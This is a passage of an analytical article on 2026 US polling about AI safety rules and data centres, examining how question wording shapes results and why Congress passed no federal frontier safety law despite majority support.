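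Safety campaigners can answer that these worries have a common source. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, told Newsweek's audience that voters were angry less about any one effect of AI than about a world "less and less in their control". If he is right, a law presented as a way to control the most powerful models might appeal to people who had never heard of training compute. But such a law would not lower electricity bills, and would soon disappoint voters who expected it to.

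### What arguments do to opinion

Opponents of safety rules argue that the rules will help China or raise costs. Pollsters could test whether such arguments change minds by randomly dividing people into groups, showing each group a different argument and one group only a neutral description, then asking everyone about the same bill. Comparing each group's answers with those of the neutral group would show each argument's effect. With 2,000 people in four groups, chance alone could often produce a gap of up to about six percentage points between two groups, so an ordinary poll would miss small effects. Participants would also answer minutes after reading a single argument, while in a real campaign people hear both sides for months.

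Published experiments of this kind on frontier rules are scarce. The Rainey Center, a think tank, tested arguments in favour of data centres. The claim that China would win the AI race without them scored 30%, slightly below the claims that AI would keep prices low (33%) and the economy growing (31%). A warning that family photos could end up in Chinese data centres scored 24%. These scores measure the relative appeal of the messages, not how many people changed their minds, and the test covered data centres rather than safety duties.

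The University of Maryland programme used a more demanding method, in which respondents judged arguments on both sides before deciding. On a treaty banning autonomous weapons, they considered the objection that restraint could give an upper hand to enemies who used such weapons, which resembles the argument about the race with China. Arguments for the treaty did better, with 74–81% finding them convincing, and 74% ended up in favour, down from 81% in 2024. Because all the respondents saw both sides, the survey can't measure how much the security argument reduced support, but a large majority still favoured the treaty after hearing it.

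Comparing polls about data centres gives a rough idea of how much wording can affect the results. Gallup's figures are from Jones (2026), *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*.

| Who asked | When and whom | What people heard | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | February–March 2026; 1,330 adult citizens | New data centres in their area, with a neutral answer that 30% chose | 49% |
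| RMG Research for the Napolitan News Service | 5–6 May 2026; 1,000 registered voters | A facility that powers high-speed internet for work, education and streaming | 40% |
| Gallup | Published in May 2026; American adults | An AI data centre in their local area | About 70% |
| NBC exit poll | November 2026; voters | A new data centre in their community | 76% |

In the RMG survey, 49% favoured a data centre (Napolitan News Service, 2026). Opposition was about 30 points higher in Gallup's poll, which was published the same month and mentioned AI but not streaming. The two firms also used different samples, so wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, treating Annenberg's 49% and NBC's 76% as a trend would exaggerate how fast opposition grew.

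Buchanan's focus groups suggest that explaining the benefits of data centres in conversation does not always persuade people. When he told participants that the centres supported GPS and Netflix, some replied that both already worked fine and asked why anyone needed more data centres.

### Why the majority did not get a federal law

By December 2026 Congress had passed no frontier safety law, and California, New York and Illinois had enacted rules that rely mainly on disclosure. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 68% supported formal review before release, which exists in America only as a voluntary arrangement. The low priority voters give the issue, organised opposition and disagreement about how to regulate could each explain why policy fell so far behind public opinion.

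AI's low salience among voters best explains how Congress could wait. In September, House leaders sent members home early despite a public appeal from 107 Democrats to stay and vote on AI, and they evidently didn't expect voters to punish them for it. On data centres, which involve much the same industry and the same public, politicians changed position within months once an unpopular building was going up nearby. The comparison is imperfect because a town can stop a data centre with a single vote, while a federal safety law needs both chambers, a president and officials who know how to enforce it.

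Salience explains less about the differences between states. Nothing suggests that Illinois voters cared more about independent audits than Californians did, yet Illinois passed an audit requirement and California dropped one. The companies' positions differed much more, since OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill while industry groups had fought California's audit. Organised opposition therefore explains more about what the laws contain. Such opposition also works best on subjects that few people vote on, because voters who would notice a data centre in their town will rarely notice a legislator removing an audit clause.

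Opposition from companies can't be the whole explanation at the federal level, because OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want national rules. People who favour regulation disagree about what the rules should be. In Annenberg's survey, a narrow majority of 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead over the states, a question that has divided the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. On Newsweek's panel, Nick Penniman of the reform group Issue One wanted product-liability rules and a new agency to evaluate AI systems before deployment. Persily thought existing liability law would be inadequate for existential risk and suggested testing and incident reports as additional safeguards. Mamo admitted that nobody had robust answers on jobs.

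These disagreements probably did little to cause the delay before the election, since Republican leaders never brought a frontier bill to the floor. They will matter more in January, when Democrats can schedule a vote and will have to choose a text. A member who wants to show voters quick action on AI may find it easier to start with data centres.
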